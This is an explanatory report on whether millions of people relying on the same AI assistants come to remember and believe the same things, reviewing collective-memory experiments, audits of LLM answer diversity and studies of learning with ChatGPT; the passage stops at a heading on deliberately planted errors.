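# Do people come to remember and believe the same things when millions consult the same AI assistant?

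## What would it mean for a population's memory to converge?

An AI assistant is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use one, and most of them choose from a handful. Some psychologists and computer scientists have warned that relying on so few sources could lead people to write, believe and remember more alike. A related worry is that an error in a widely used assistant can reach a great many people at about the same time. Research comes from the psychology of memory, measurements of the assistants' answers and mathematical models of how errors spread. No study appears to have followed a population of assistant users and measured whether their memories grew more alike, so any conclusion has to combine results on separate parts of the argument.

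Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing the radio, while Russians credit Alexander Popov and honour him every year on a national Radio Day. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven large language models, the systems that AI assistants run on, about this and twenty similar disputes in twelve languages. Marconi appeared in nearly every answer about the radio, whatever the language. Popov appeared in 85% of answers to questions in Russian and 48% of answers to questions in other languages.

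Suppose 10,000 English speakers ask one assistant the question in the same week, and a month later a researcher asks each of them how radio began. Before using the assistant, they had picked up different versions from school, films and relatives. If most of them now tell the same story, including and omitting the same people, their memories have converged. Guey and colleagues did only the first half of such a study, recording what the models display without involving any users.

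### Two senses of collective memory

The study of collective memory goes back to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs (1877–1945), and the term has two senses. In psychology it often means the memories that members of a group share. *Collective minds* (Momennejad, 2022), a review of experiments on groups, uses it this way, for the convergence of memories within a network or community. In history and sociology it also means a shared past that a group treats as part of its identity. *Collective Memory from a Psychological Perspective* (Hirst, Yamashiro and Coman, 2018) gives the example of Germany's struggle with its part in the mass murder of Jews, which does much to define Germans' sense of national identity.

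Scholars also disagree about whether collective memory is in public symbols, such as monuments and archives, or in the minds of a group's members. According to Hirst and colleagues, Halbwachs never made clear which he meant, though he did write that "it is individuals as group members who remember" (reprinted in Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, *The Collective Memory Reader*, 2011).

These differences limit what each kind of evidence can show. In laboratory studies of group memory, strangers typically study invented material and then discuss it. These studies bear on shared memory, and the researchers deliberately leave identity aside. People can share a memory that doesn't involve their identity, as ten million people would if they all remembered the same wrong boiling point for ethanol. The audit by Guey and colleagues covers national heroes, so it bears on identity, but only on its public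 side.

### Memory, belief, wording and display

Halbwachs used "remember" strictly. In *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, a chapter of his posthumous book, he writes that he remembers Reims because he lived there for a year, but only knows that Joan of Arc had Charles VII consecrated there. He called his knowledge of public events he had followed in the newspapers a "borrowed memory". Nearly everything that people learn about the past from an assistant is borrowed in this sense. Experimental psychologists use the term more broadly and count recall of a text as memory, including recall of an answer that someone read on a screen last month.

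In this research, "forgetting" means that something comes to mind less readily, as Hirst and Coman explain in *Building a collective memory* (2018). They write that Turks may know about the Armenian genocide without its coming readily to mind when they think about their country. A population could therefore keep all its knowledge while the part that people bring up grows more uniform.

Belief is what a person takes to be true, which can differ from what they remember. A person may remember that an assistant credited Popov but think it was wrong, or be sure that Popov came first without knowing where that belief came from. Researchers also test belief and memory differently. Momennejad describes an experiment in which participants rated how believable statements were, whereas in a memory experiment they would have written down what they recalled.

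Wording is easier to measure than memory or belief, because people leave so much text behind. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that reliance on the same models risks standardizing both language and reasoning. These two effects need separate evidence, since people who let an assistant polish their letters may end up with the same phrases but quite different recollections. What a source displays is also distinct from what people remember or believe, as the radio example shows. It determines what people can take in, but some will skim it, doubt it or soon forget it.

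### Convergence, common shift and accuracy

A population's memories converge when they become more alike, whether or not the average changes. Three people might estimate the attendance at a rally at 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. If they say 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000 after consulting an assistant, their average has risen by 10,000 but they are as far apart as before, so they have shifted together without converging. If they all say 40,000 instead, they have converged, although their average is unchanged. An experiment that reports only the average change cannot show whether people became more alike.

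Whether they became more accurate depends on the true figure. If it was 40, the three who converged on 40 are now right. If it was 80, the three who shifted upward moved closer to the truth, though they still disagree. In that case, the three who converged on 40 have a shared error, a mistake that many people hold because they took it from the same source.

For memory, researchers score convergence pair by pair. Geana, Duker and Coman (2019), in *An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks*, count the items that both people remembered, add the items that both forgot, and divide by the number of items studied:

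similarity of a pair = (both remembered + both forgotten) / items studied

A group's convergence is the average over all its pairs of people. Three people make three pairs, Geana and colleagues' sixteen-member groups each make 120, and the 10,000 people who asked about the radio would make almost 50 million.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla read an account with ten details, write down what they remember, talk about it, and then write down what they remember again.

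| | Before talking | After talking |
|---|---|---|
| Ana recalls details | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 |
| Ben recalls details | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Carla recalls details | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Ana and Ben agree on | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ana and Carla agree on | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ben and Carla agree on | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Convergence score | 0.60 | 0.87 |

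The score has risen a great deal, and everyone remembers less than before. (The example exaggerates the rise for clarity. In the groups Geana and colleagues studied, the average rise was 0.089 or 0.040, depending on how the conversations were arranged.) Much of the new agreement comes from the friends forgetting the same items. *Bridge ties bind collective memories* (Momennejad, Duker and Coman, 2019) uses a score that leaves out joint forgetting. It divides the number of items both people remembered by the number at least one of them remembered. On that measure, the three friends' score rises only from 0.60 to 0.76.

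False memories make the score even harder to interpret. Say that detail 10 is the year of the event. Ana and Ben had it right at first, but Carla gave a wrong year in conversation, and now all three give hers. In the coding that Momennejad describes, an item earns a 1 for correct recall and a 0 otherwise, so the three count as agreeing, as they would if each gave a different wrong year. A study of shared error therefore has to record the wrong answers people give as well as the details they leave out. Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*. Their participants studied lists of related words that left out one obvious word (such as "wind", "breathe" and "fresh" without "air"), and the researchers scored agreement on the missing words separately. After conversation, agreement had risen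 on both the listed words and the missing ones.

The score can also rise without people influencing each other, so a population that only became better informed would look more convergent. If everyone independently remembers two thirds of the details, and every detail is equally memorable, two people will agree on about 56% of them by chance (2/3 × 2/3 plus 1/3 × 1/3). If everyone independently remembers nine tenths, they will agree on 82%.

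Whether memory converges also depends on which population is measured. Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016), in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, built small communities in the laboratory, some of them split into two subgroups that hardly talked to each other. The subgroups generally converged on different "facts", according to Scientific American's *The Shared Past That Wasn't*. The same could happen with Russian and English speakers who ask about the radio. Memories could become more alike within each group without the difference between the groups shrinking.

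### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. OpenAI says in its privacy policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT Factual Accuracy Disclaimer*, that ChatGPT works by "predicting the words most likely to appear next", and that these may not be the most accurate ones. The model learns in training which words are likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training material: the public internet, partner organizations, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide. Further training then adjusts the model's behaviour before release. Everyone who uses a given model draws on the results of the same training.

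At each step the model assigns probabilities to many possible next pieces of text, and the software normally picks among them partly by chance, so two people who type the same question will often get different sentences. The content varies much less when one answer dominates the training material. *Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns of Large Language Models* (Synder, 2024) quotes wording from OpenAI's terms of use in which the company tells customers that many users may ask what colour the sky is and receive the same reply.

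In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI answers vary in content, regardless of wording. They wrote 1,000 open-ended requests that allow many good answers and collected ten answers to each request from each of six models. Another model then grouped answers together if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other. Ten answers formed only 2.3 to 3.7 groups on average, depending on the model, even though the researchers had chosen the requests for the variety of answers they produce.

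Many assistants also store notes about a user's earlier conversations and add the relevant ones to a new question. Tan and colleagues found that with such notes, the share of requests for which all ten answers fell into a single group rose from about 6% to about 34%. This narrowing need not make different users more alike, because the notes pull each person's answers toward that person's own past preferences, which could just as well make two people's answers more different. The study compared repeated answers based on one user's history, not answers to different users.

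With retrieval, the assistant looks up documents, often by web search, and the model answers from them as well as from its training. Its answers then depend on which pages the search returns, so they can differ between places and from week to week. Retrieval can supply facts more recent than the training material, but the model may still report them incorrectly. OpenAI tells parents in *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* that ChatGPT can misunderstand, misquote or mix up the sources it provides.

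When a company replaces a model, the usual answer to a question can change for all its users at once. A correction made this way reaches people who ask afterward, but not someone who asked last year and still remembers the old answer.

### The links in the argument

For assistants to make a population's memory converge, and converge on errors, five things have to hold.

1. Many people put the same kinds of question to the same few assistants.
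2. The answers they get are similar in content, across users and across products. Differences between languages, retrieved pages and stored notes all work against this.
3. People take the answers into memory. They may instead forget them, or remember only that the assistant can be asked again. *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), a paper on how language models present collective memory, expressly leaves aside what their use does to the memory of users. Asking people directly will not settle it either, if Halbwachs was right that we often present as our own convictions thoughts we have borrowed from a newspaper or a book.
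4. Variety across people falls. The comparison here is with the sources that the assistant displaces, and those were never perfectly diverse. Where a single school textbook used to supply everyone's version, an assistant that mentions a rival claim could increase the variety.
5. The errors persist, through model updates, corrections and contact with other sources. Without this link there may still be convergence, possibly on the truth.

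The effect shrinks quickly when only some people ask, only some of them get the same answer, and only some of those remember it. Suppose 30% of a country asks about an event, 80% of them receive the same mistaken detail, and a quarter of those still remember it a year later. Then 6% of the population holds the error. In a country of 50 million, that is 3 million people with the same false memory, yet memories of the event across the whole country may be about as varied as before.

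## How do groups of people come to remember the same things?

Most of what psychologists know about how memories become shared comes from studies of conversation. People talk about events soon after they happen, and the news travels quickly. *Memory's Malleability* (Brown, Kouri and Hirst, 2012) describes a study of 33 students who visited a morgue on a field trip. After three rounds of retelling, 881 people knew about the visit.

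Conversation can change a listener's memory in two ways. The listener may adopt a detail from the speaker, true or false, which psychologists call social contagion of memory. The listener may also find it harder to recall related details that the speaker left out, which is called socially shared retrieval-induced forgetting. Both effects make the two people's memories more alike.

### Taking over other people's errors

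Henry Roediger, Michelle Meade and Erik Bergman set out the usual test of whether one person's memory error spreads to another in *Social Contagion of Memory* (2001). A participant looks at pictures of household scenes, such as a kitchen, with an accomplice of the researchers who poses as another participant. The two take turns naming objects they remember, and the accomplice includes a few that were not in the picture, such as a toaster. The participant then lists, alone, everything they remember from each scene. The error has spread if these participants list the toaster more often than participants whose partner never mentioned one.

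The usual explanation is source confusion. Having just looked at a kitchen and then talked about it, the participant can easily mistake hearing about a toaster for seeing one. In a later experiment by Meade and Roediger, which Brown and colleagues summarize, participants more often adopted false details that fit the scene, though they also adopted some that did not. According to Valle and colleagues, a similar problem arises in everyday life because false events that match a person's attitudes feel familiar, which makes it harder to work out where the memory came from.

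Participants might also write down "toaster" because they trust their partner's memory, even though they remember that only their partner mentioned it. That would be a change in belief, and it is impossible to tell from the list alone which of the two has happened.

According to Brown and colleagues, the person who talks the most in a conversation has the most influence on what the group later remembers, and appears to have more influence than someone the group regards as an expert.

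### Forgetting what the speaker leaves out

Psychologists first found retrieval-induced forgetting in people working alone. In 1994 Anderson, Bjork and Bjork had participants study pairs of words such as fruit–apple, fruit–orange and drinks–scotch, then practise some of the pairs by completing prompts such as "fruit–ap". On a later test the participants remembered "apple" well. But they remembered "orange" less well than "scotch", although they had practised neither, because recalling one fruit had made another harder to recall.

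Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007), in *Silence Is Not Golden*, showed that the same thing happens to people who only listen. Two people studied the same material, and then one recalled part of it aloud while the other listened. The material was word pairs in one experiment and stories in another, and in a third the two people talked freely. In all three, listeners later had trouble recalling unmentioned details related to what they had heard.

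To measure the effect, researchers compare three kinds of detail. Drost-Lopez and Coman (2018), in *Forgetting in Social Chains*, had participants read about four fictional volunteers in the Peace Corps, an American programme that sends volunteers abroad. Each volunteer had four projects. Participants then heard a recorded radio interview that covered two projects of each of two volunteers, and afterward they typed what they remembered of the original text. These are the results for 32 people who heard the programme introduced in a favourable way, with examples from one version of the interview:

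| Kind of detail | Example | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the interview | Rachel protects endangered species | 69% |
| Left out, though the interview covered the same volunteer | Rachel distributes natural fertilizer | 42% |
| About a volunteer the interview never mentioned | Any of Jim's projects | 54% |

Mentioning a project raised recall of it by 15 percentage points, and leaving it out while mentioning the same volunteer's other projects lowered recall by 12, both relative to the projects of volunteers who were never mentioned. Covering a subject selectively can therefore make people forget the omitted details more than not covering the subject at all.

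Psychologists believe this happens because attentive listeners silently recall the material along with the speaker. When the interview turns to Rachel, all four of her projects start to come to mind, and the listener has to push two of them aside to follow the speaker. Those two then stay harder to remember. In an experiment by Cuc and colleagues, listeners who checked the speaker's accuracy forgot more than listeners who judged how fluently the speaker talked. Listeners have to search their own memories to check accuracy, but not to judge fluency.

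Another theory holds that hearing about two projects ties them so firmly to Rachel's name that they get in the way of the others at the test, with no suppression involved. In *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared the theories by using words that come to mind quickly for a category and others that come to mind slowly. If listeners suppress competitors, they should forget only the quick words, since the slow ones offer little competition. If the mentioned words get in the way, listeners should forget both kinds. In 28 pairs of Chinese university students, the listeners forgot only the quick words. A second experiment with 28 new pairs, who studied the list twice, had the same result. That favours suppression, although earlier experiments on people working alone had mixed results on whether it matters how quickly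 a word comes to mind.

If the finding holds outside word lists, a selective account is most likely to weaken people's memory of details it leaves out that they already know well. For example, an answer that credits Marconi with the radio might make it harder for a Russian engineer who knows both names to recall Popov, but have no effect on someone who has barely heard of Popov.

The forgetting may also be brief. In *Investigating the Cognitive Neural Mechanisms of Socially Shared Retrieval-Induced Forgetting* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), 28 adults watched a partner's typed answers appear on a screen, six times each, and judged whether each word came from the list they had studied. Later that day, they were less likely to recall related words that had been left out than baseline words, by between 5 and 11 percentage points. The next day this difference had disappeared, but they still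 recalled the words they had seen on the screen more often than comparable baseline words. Over longer periods, hearing the same details repeatedly may do more to make people's memories alike than forgetting the same omitted details.

The effect also depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. In earlier work that Drost-Lopez and Coman describe, Princeton students showed the forgetting effect after listening to another Princeton student but not after listening to a Yale student. Researchers disagree about whether the speaker has to be present. Chen and colleagues argue that a real partner is necessary and cite an experiment in which recordings had no effect. Yet the people in the table above took part online and heard only a recording.

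### From pairs to networks

In 2016 Coman and colleagues tested whether these effects add up across a group. They brought together fourteen communities of ten people, with the members of each community in the same room at separate computers. Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016) describes the procedure. Participants read about the four Peace Corps volunteers and typed what they remembered about each. They then had three online chats of two and a half minutes, each with a different partner, and took turns recalling the stories. Finally, they again typed what they remembered. Each session took 30 to 40 minutes.

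The researchers varied who talked to whom. The clustered communities were split into two subgroups of five, and only one person in each subgroup talked to someone in the other. The unclustered communities had no such division. Everyone in both kinds of community had three conversations, and nobody knew how the community was arranged.

Momennejad reports in a later review that memories became more alike across whole communities, and more so in unclustered communities than in clustered ones. Memories aligned most between two people who had chatted with each other. They aligned less between two people who had never chatted but shared a partner, and the effect weakened with each further step. Some people in the clustered communities were up to five steps apart, which explains why those communities converged less.

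Geana and colleagues used a scoring method from the 2016 experiment to connect this group result to what happens between two people. Their participants read a story about six days in the life of a man called Brett. For each person, a detail gained a point whenever it came up in one of that person's chats, and lost a point whenever a chat covered other events of the same day but left it out. A detail that came up in three chats and was passed over in a fourth would score 2. People tended to recall high-scoring details better after the chats than before, and to forget low-scoring ones. This pattern held for 119 of 144 participants, so what people discussed in their own chats helps explain how the group's memory formed.

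The effect of clustering is much less certain. Geana and colleagues found the opposite of the 2016 result, with convergence rising by 0.089 in their clustered networks and by only 0.040 in the unclustered ones. They had the people who linked the clusters talk first, so details from one cluster could enter another early and then circulate there. They also compared only nine networks, because they discarded three of the original twelve after several participants in those three recalled very little.

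Momennejad and colleagues directly tested how the order of conversations affects convergence. They formed twelve networks of sixteen students, each made up of four clusters of four. Everyone read a story with 30 details about two boys who skip school, then had four chats, one with someone from another cluster and three within their own. The chat with the outsider came first in six networks and last in the other six. Convergence rose by 0.22 on average when that chat came first and by 0.18 when it came last.

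The p-value for this difference is 0.052. If the order of the conversations made no difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 5% of such experiments. The result narrowly misses the customary cut-off of 0.05, but that matters less than the range of plausible values for the difference, which runs from roughly zero to 0.07. Although 192 people took part, the comparison has only twelve data points, one for each network. The effect of order is worth testing again with more groups, but this result is too weak to support advice on how to arrange conversations. It doesn't cast doubt on the larger finding that memories converged under both orders.

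When the bridging chats came last, each member of a cluster had just heard from a different outsider and had no chance to discuss it with the rest. Members of the same cluster ended up less alike in this condition. Their similarity rose by 0.21, compared with 0.27 in the other condition, and the statistical evidence is stronger here (p = 0.006). Momennejad and colleagues expect that more rounds of talk within clusters would make members more alike in both conditions, so some of the gap may reflect when the experiment stopped.

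These findings reveal little about errors. Fewer than 1% of the details that students recalled in the bridging experiment were distorted, and the researchers counted small slips, such as "computer" for "laptop", as correct. Valle and colleagues designed their word lists to produce more errors by leaving an obvious word out of each. They put 170 people in seventeen networks of ten, eight of which were clustered. After three conversations, participants recalled more of both the listed words and the missing ones. They did not recall more unrelated wrong words, so conversation was not simply making them guess more freely.

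False memories rose somewhat more in the unclustered networks (p = 0.056), and correct recall rose somewhat more in the clustered ones (p = 0.053). Clustered networks also converged more on the listed words (p = 0.06 or 0.03, depending on the analysis). Clustering had no detectable effect on convergence on the missing words. These differences are all small and near the cut-off for statistical significance. The study also does not separate two sources of false memories, since participants may think of a missing word themselves or pick it up from a partner. Conversation made memories more alike in all of these experiments, but the arrangement of conversations that did so most differed between them.

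### A public figure and the people who listen

The closest human precedent for a widely used assistant is a public figure whom many people hear and then discuss. In *Mnemonic convergence*, Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012) found that such a person's influence on memory carries over into later conversations only when the two people talking have similar attitudes. In *Cognition through a social network*, Coman and Hirst (2012) conclude that both the strengthening of mentioned details and the forgetting of omitted ones can pass from one person through a second to a third.

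Suppose the residents of a town have all read four reasons for closing a hospital, and the mayor then gives a speech about two of them. Afterwards, one resident who heard it finds those two easier to recall and the other two harder. That evening she talks to a neighbour who missed the speech, and she brings up the mayor's two reasons. If the neighbour shares her outlook, he recalls the reasons along with her and his memory shifts in the same direction; otherwise, the mayor's influence stops with her. Since people often discuss public affairs with those who agree with them, the speech's effect on memory could spread widely among the mayor's supporters but hardly at all beyond them.

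The 2012 team also used this rule in a computer simulation of larger communities. The outcome depended on the community's size, the number of conversations and the layout of the network.

Drost-Lopez and Coman measured how far the influence travels by forming 64 chains of three people. The first person in each chain heard the radio interview about the Peace Corps volunteers. The researchers then edited the recording to match what that person recalled and played it to the second person, whose recall determined what the third person heard. In half of the chains, the introduction described American actions abroad as helpful, and in the other half it described them as interventionist. The researchers expected American listeners to identify less with the speaker in the interventionist version.

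With the favourable introduction, the original interview reduced the first person's recall of related details by 12 percentage points and the second person's by 7. The effect was gone by the third person. With the unfavourable introduction, the interview did not reliably cause forgetting in anyone in the chain. The statistical evidence that the two introductions differed is borderline. In both conditions, only the first person had better memory for the projects that the interview mentioned. One likely reason is that the first person failed to recall 36% of those projects, so the second person never heard about them and may have suppressed them instead.

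*Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities* (Enz and Coman, 2020), a related experiment, found even less influence. It traced what "seed" individuals recalled through a series of chats. The groups' memories converged, but the seeds had little effect on what the groups came to remember.

The influence seems stronger when everyone in a group hears the same speaker directly. In *The Synchronization of Collective Beliefs*, Vlasceanu, Morais and colleagues (2020) formed fourteen networks of twelve people and had them rate how strongly they believed 24 statements about raising children, eight of which were myths. Everyone in seven of the networks then listened to a recording of someone recalling eight of the true statements, while the other networks did an unrelated task. All participants then had three or four chats about the statements and rated the statements again afterward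 and a week later.

According to Princeton Insights' *How do our beliefs converge?*, participants believed related statements less when the speaker had left them out, and these statements did not come up in later conversations. People who had heard the speaker also changed their beliefs in more similar ways than people who had not, and this effect was still present a week later. The researchers presented the voice as that of an earlier participant to rule out the influence of expertise.

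The control networks heard no recording, so they lacked both a common source and a reminder of any of the statements. The comparison cannot separate these two effects. To isolate the effect of a common source, the experiment would need a third set of networks in which each person heard a recording with a different selection of statements. The experiment also measured belief, so it supports a conclusion about memory only indirectly.

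### When one source talks to everyone

Laboratory groups are tiny, so researchers use simulations to study larger ones. In *Memory Transmission in Small Groups and Large Networks*, Luhmann and Rajaram (2015) placed simulated people in large, realistic social networks and gave them the memory processes that experiments had found in small groups. The simulated people influenced their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. PsyPost's *Information is contagious among social connections* reports that this influence weakened with distance and levelled off after six steps. Distance in such a network helps keep people's memories different, because a story that starts in one town has faded or changed by the time it reaches another.

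A source that talks to everyone removes that protection. Each person is one step from the source, and any two people are two steps apart, whether the population is ten or ten million. The details the source selects can reach everyone directly, without being passed from person to person.

A common source can also make people more alike without making any of them remember more. Suppose that people know ten details of an event and each of them hears an account that covers five. Assume that they later recall each mentioned detail with a probability of 70% and each omitted one with a probability of 40%, which is close to the figures in the table above. On average, everyone recalls 5.5 details. If each person heard a different random selection of five, two people would agree on about 50.5% of the details, counting those that both recalled and those that both forgot. If everyone heard the same five,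 they would agree on 55%:

different accounts: 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

same account: ½ × (0.7² + 0.3²) + ½ × (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.55

The difference of 0.045 is about as large as the rise Geana and colleagues measured in their unclustered groups after two to four conversations each. The difference would be the same for any number of people. Seeing the same selection repeatedly could increase it, and answers that vary from user to user would reduce it.

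Unlike influence between conversation partners, influence between an assistant and its users also runs mostly one way. When people reminisce together, they change each other's memories, and the group may settle on a mixture of what its members remembered. What one user tells an assistant normally has no effect on the answer the next user gets, at least until the company updates the model. A broadcaster's influence is mostly one-way too, but a broadcaster gives everyone the same programme, whereas an assistant answers each person's own questions.

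These differences limit how far the experiments apply. In nearly all of them, participants had studied the same material minutes before they talked about it. People often consult an assistant about things they do not know, and they cannot forget facts they never learned, such as the existence of a rival inventor. For such questions contagion is more relevant, and experiments on false memories induced by chatbots test it more directly. Even people who know the subject may not forget what an answer omits if they read it without thinking back to what they knew. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who only reread some of the word pairs did not forget the others.

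The materials were also much simpler than history. Participants recalled separate facts, and each fact was scored independently. People tend to understand real events by how one led to another. *Emergence of Collective Memories* (Lee, Ramenzoni and Holme, 2010) therefore models a person's memory of history as a network of events and the links between them. Two people could recall the same ten facts about a war but disagree about what caused it, and their memories would still count as identical under the convergence score.

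Perhaps the greatest limitation is that most of these experiments tested memory within the hour. The longest follow-up, a one-week survey by Vlasceanu and colleagues, measured beliefs rather than memory, and 115 of the 168 participants completed it.

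## What does consulting an assistant do to one person's memory?

Someone who asks an assistant who invented the radio may remember the answer a month later, including any mistake in it, or may remember only that the assistant can supply it again. Psychologists call the second case transactive memory, a division of labour in which people remember who or what holds the information instead of the information itself.

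### Remembering whom to ask

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the theory in the 1980s by thinking about couples. One partner may know when the car insurance runs out and the other the names of the neighbours' children, and each knows what to ask the other. Together they can draw on more than either could remember alone. In 1991 Wegner, Erber and Raymond compared dating couples with pairs of strangers on a memory task. When nobody told them who should remember what, the couples remembered more than the strangers. When the researchers assigned each person subjects to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, apparently because the assignments conflicted with how they already divided the task.

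Teams at work also have a transactive memory, which Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) describe in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* as a shared understanding of who knows what and who is responsible for it. Teams whose transactive memory works well find the right expertise faster and perform better, but many teams overlook what their own members know.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner extended the theory to the internet in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia into a computer, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Those who expected the computer to erase the trivia later recalled more of it than those who expected the computer to save it. In another experiment, people were better at naming the folder that held a statement than at recalling the statement. That comparison is biased towards the folders, because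 participants got a prompt for each folder but had to recall the statements unaided.

The best-known challenge to this work concerns a different experiment in the same paper. Sparrow and colleagues had reported that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, which slows them down when they name the colour in which a computer-related word is printed. Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018, as one of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and did not find the effect. Their result leaves open whether people remember less when they expect a computer to keep the information. Schooler and Storm tested that claim in 2021 and found that people did remember saved information less well, provided they had reason to think the saving was reliable.

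In a 2024 meta-analysis, Gong and Yang found stronger effects among people who searched on phones than among those who used computers, and weaker effects among people who already knew a good deal. The studies they pooled measured things as different as mental effort and confidence in one's own abilities, so the combined result doesn't show how much memory a person loses by relying on search. Overall, the evidence suggests that people sometimes commit less to memory when they trust that they can look it up.

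An assistant fits this theory only in part. It holds information so that the user doesn't have to remember it, and the user knows to look there. But partners in a couple know fairly well what they can rely on each other to remember correctly, and this is much harder to learn about an assistant. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that language models may present invented or outdated information confidently. The assistant also doesn't depend on its user to remember things for it, as partners depend on each other.

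The larger difference is visible only across many people. In a town of 1,000 couples, one person in each couple may be the one who remembers local history, each with a slightly different version. If all the couples rely on one assistant instead, a single source replaces those 1,000. Encyclopedias and national newspapers were shared sources long before assistants, but people rarely consulted them about nearly everything.

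Reliance of this kind also makes convergence harder to measure. The usual similarity formula counts details that both people have forgotten as agreement, so two people who have forgotten all ten details of an event get a perfect score. They also agree if they both read out the answer from the same assistant. The score would therefore show complete convergence in a population that remembers nothing about the subject. To distinguish shared memories from this kind of agreement, researchers have to test people without the assistant as well, and use a score that leaves out details both people have forgotten.

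### Studying with an assistant

People who remember little of what an assistant tells them also remember few of its errors, but they have less knowledge of their own to help them notice later ones.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) has the longest delay before testing. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business students at a Brazilian university to prepare a ten-minute presentation about artificial intelligence over two weeks, either with ChatGPT or without any AI tools. About 45 days later, he invited them back without telling them why and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test. Of the 85 who took it, those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% right and the others got 68.5%.

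The ChatGPT group had also studied for less time, an average of 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret because ChatGPT saves students time, and those who studied briefly with it may differ in other ways from those who studied briefly without it. The full gap is probably more useful to someone deciding how to study.

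Barcaui describes the result as faster forgetting, but he did not test students right after the presentations, and his forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place. Each student was also assigned one topic to present, but the test covered all the topics, so part of every score depended on material the student had not been assigned. Nobody checked whether the comparison group had avoided AI.

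These averages also don't show whether the ChatGPT users remembered the *same* things. If students' answers were independent of each other, two ChatGPT users who each got 57.5% right would match on about 51% of the questions, and two other students who each got 68.5% right would match on about 57%. ChatGPT may therefore have made the students slightly less alike because they knew less. But its users could have matched more often than 51% if it explained a topic to all of them in the same way. Barcaui should be able to calculate the actual figure from each student's answers to each question.

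Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, come closer to measuring similarity. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden using either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people received the same search results either as a list of linked websites or as a summary like ChatGPT's. A third experiment compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI summaries.

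Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports that people who learned from summaries spent less time learning and felt they had learned less than people who followed links. Their advice was also shorter and more alike. If the similarity also holds in the second experiment, where both groups had the same results to draw on, the summary itself made their advice more alike. Readers of a summary all get the same selection of material instead of choosing which pages to open and what to take from each.

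That evidence shows what people wrote straight after reading, which may be less than they knew. A person may know ten things about tomatoes and mention three, and someone who cares less about the task will mention fewer. The participants were paid the same however good their advice was, and at least in the early experiments the friend they advised was imaginary. A memory test some weeks later would show whether their knowledge had narrowed along with their advice.

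*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) followed people for longer and recorded how they searched. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day for eight days learning about nutrition, using either ChatGPT or Google with its AI summaries switched off. Of 80 people invited, only 35 finished, 14 with ChatGPT and 21 with Google. The ChatGPT group scored 11.6 on the final test and the Google group 12.9. A one-sided test, which considers only the possibility that ChatGPT users did worse, gave a p-value of 0.069, and a two-sided test would give about 0.14. With so few people, the results are compatible with either a sizeable disadvantage for ChatGPT or none.

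One test question asked participants to compare animal and plant sources of protein, and 21% of the ChatGPT group answered it correctly, against 57% of the Google group. Participants had noted in their diaries that ChatGPT suggested meat by default. One wrote that it "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat." Mittal and colleagues suggest that this default explains the missing knowledge. If so, people who never met had the same gap because they had used the same product, which would support the idea that sharing an assistant makes people's knowledge converge. But the groups were small, with three correct answers out of 14 and 12 out of 21, and the researchers picked out this question after looking at the questions one by one.

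The diaries also contain evidence against convergence. About a third of the ChatGPT entries described starting with a narrow, personal question, such as how much protein someone of a certain height and weight should eat, compared with 4% of the Google entries. People who ask about themselves get different answers from one another, so each may learn less of the subject without learning the same part of it as others.

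The difference most relevant to errors is that Google users described checking what they read more often than ChatGPT users did. Google users described 31 checks in 140 diary entries, mostly against another website. ChatGPT users described seven in 98 entries, and only three of those involved another source. Someone who opens several websites has more chances to notice that one of them is wrong.

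Other research suggests that language models can help students learn. *The calculator analogy* summarizes four meta-analyses from 2025, all of which found that students who used language models tended to gain more knowledge. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools twelve randomized trials of personalized learning aids based on language models, with 955 students in total. Students given the aids had knowledge scores about half a standard deviation higher on average. But results varied so much between trials that a new one could plausibly show anything from a large loss to a very large gain, and the reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

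These results need not conflict with Barcaui's. A tool that quizzes medical students makes them work to remember, which is known to strengthen memory. Students who let ChatGPT assemble a presentation can skip that effort. How people use an assistant probably matters more than whether they use one. Most everyday questions are closer to the presentation case, because the person wants an answer and doesn't plan to study it.

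### Errors planted on purpose

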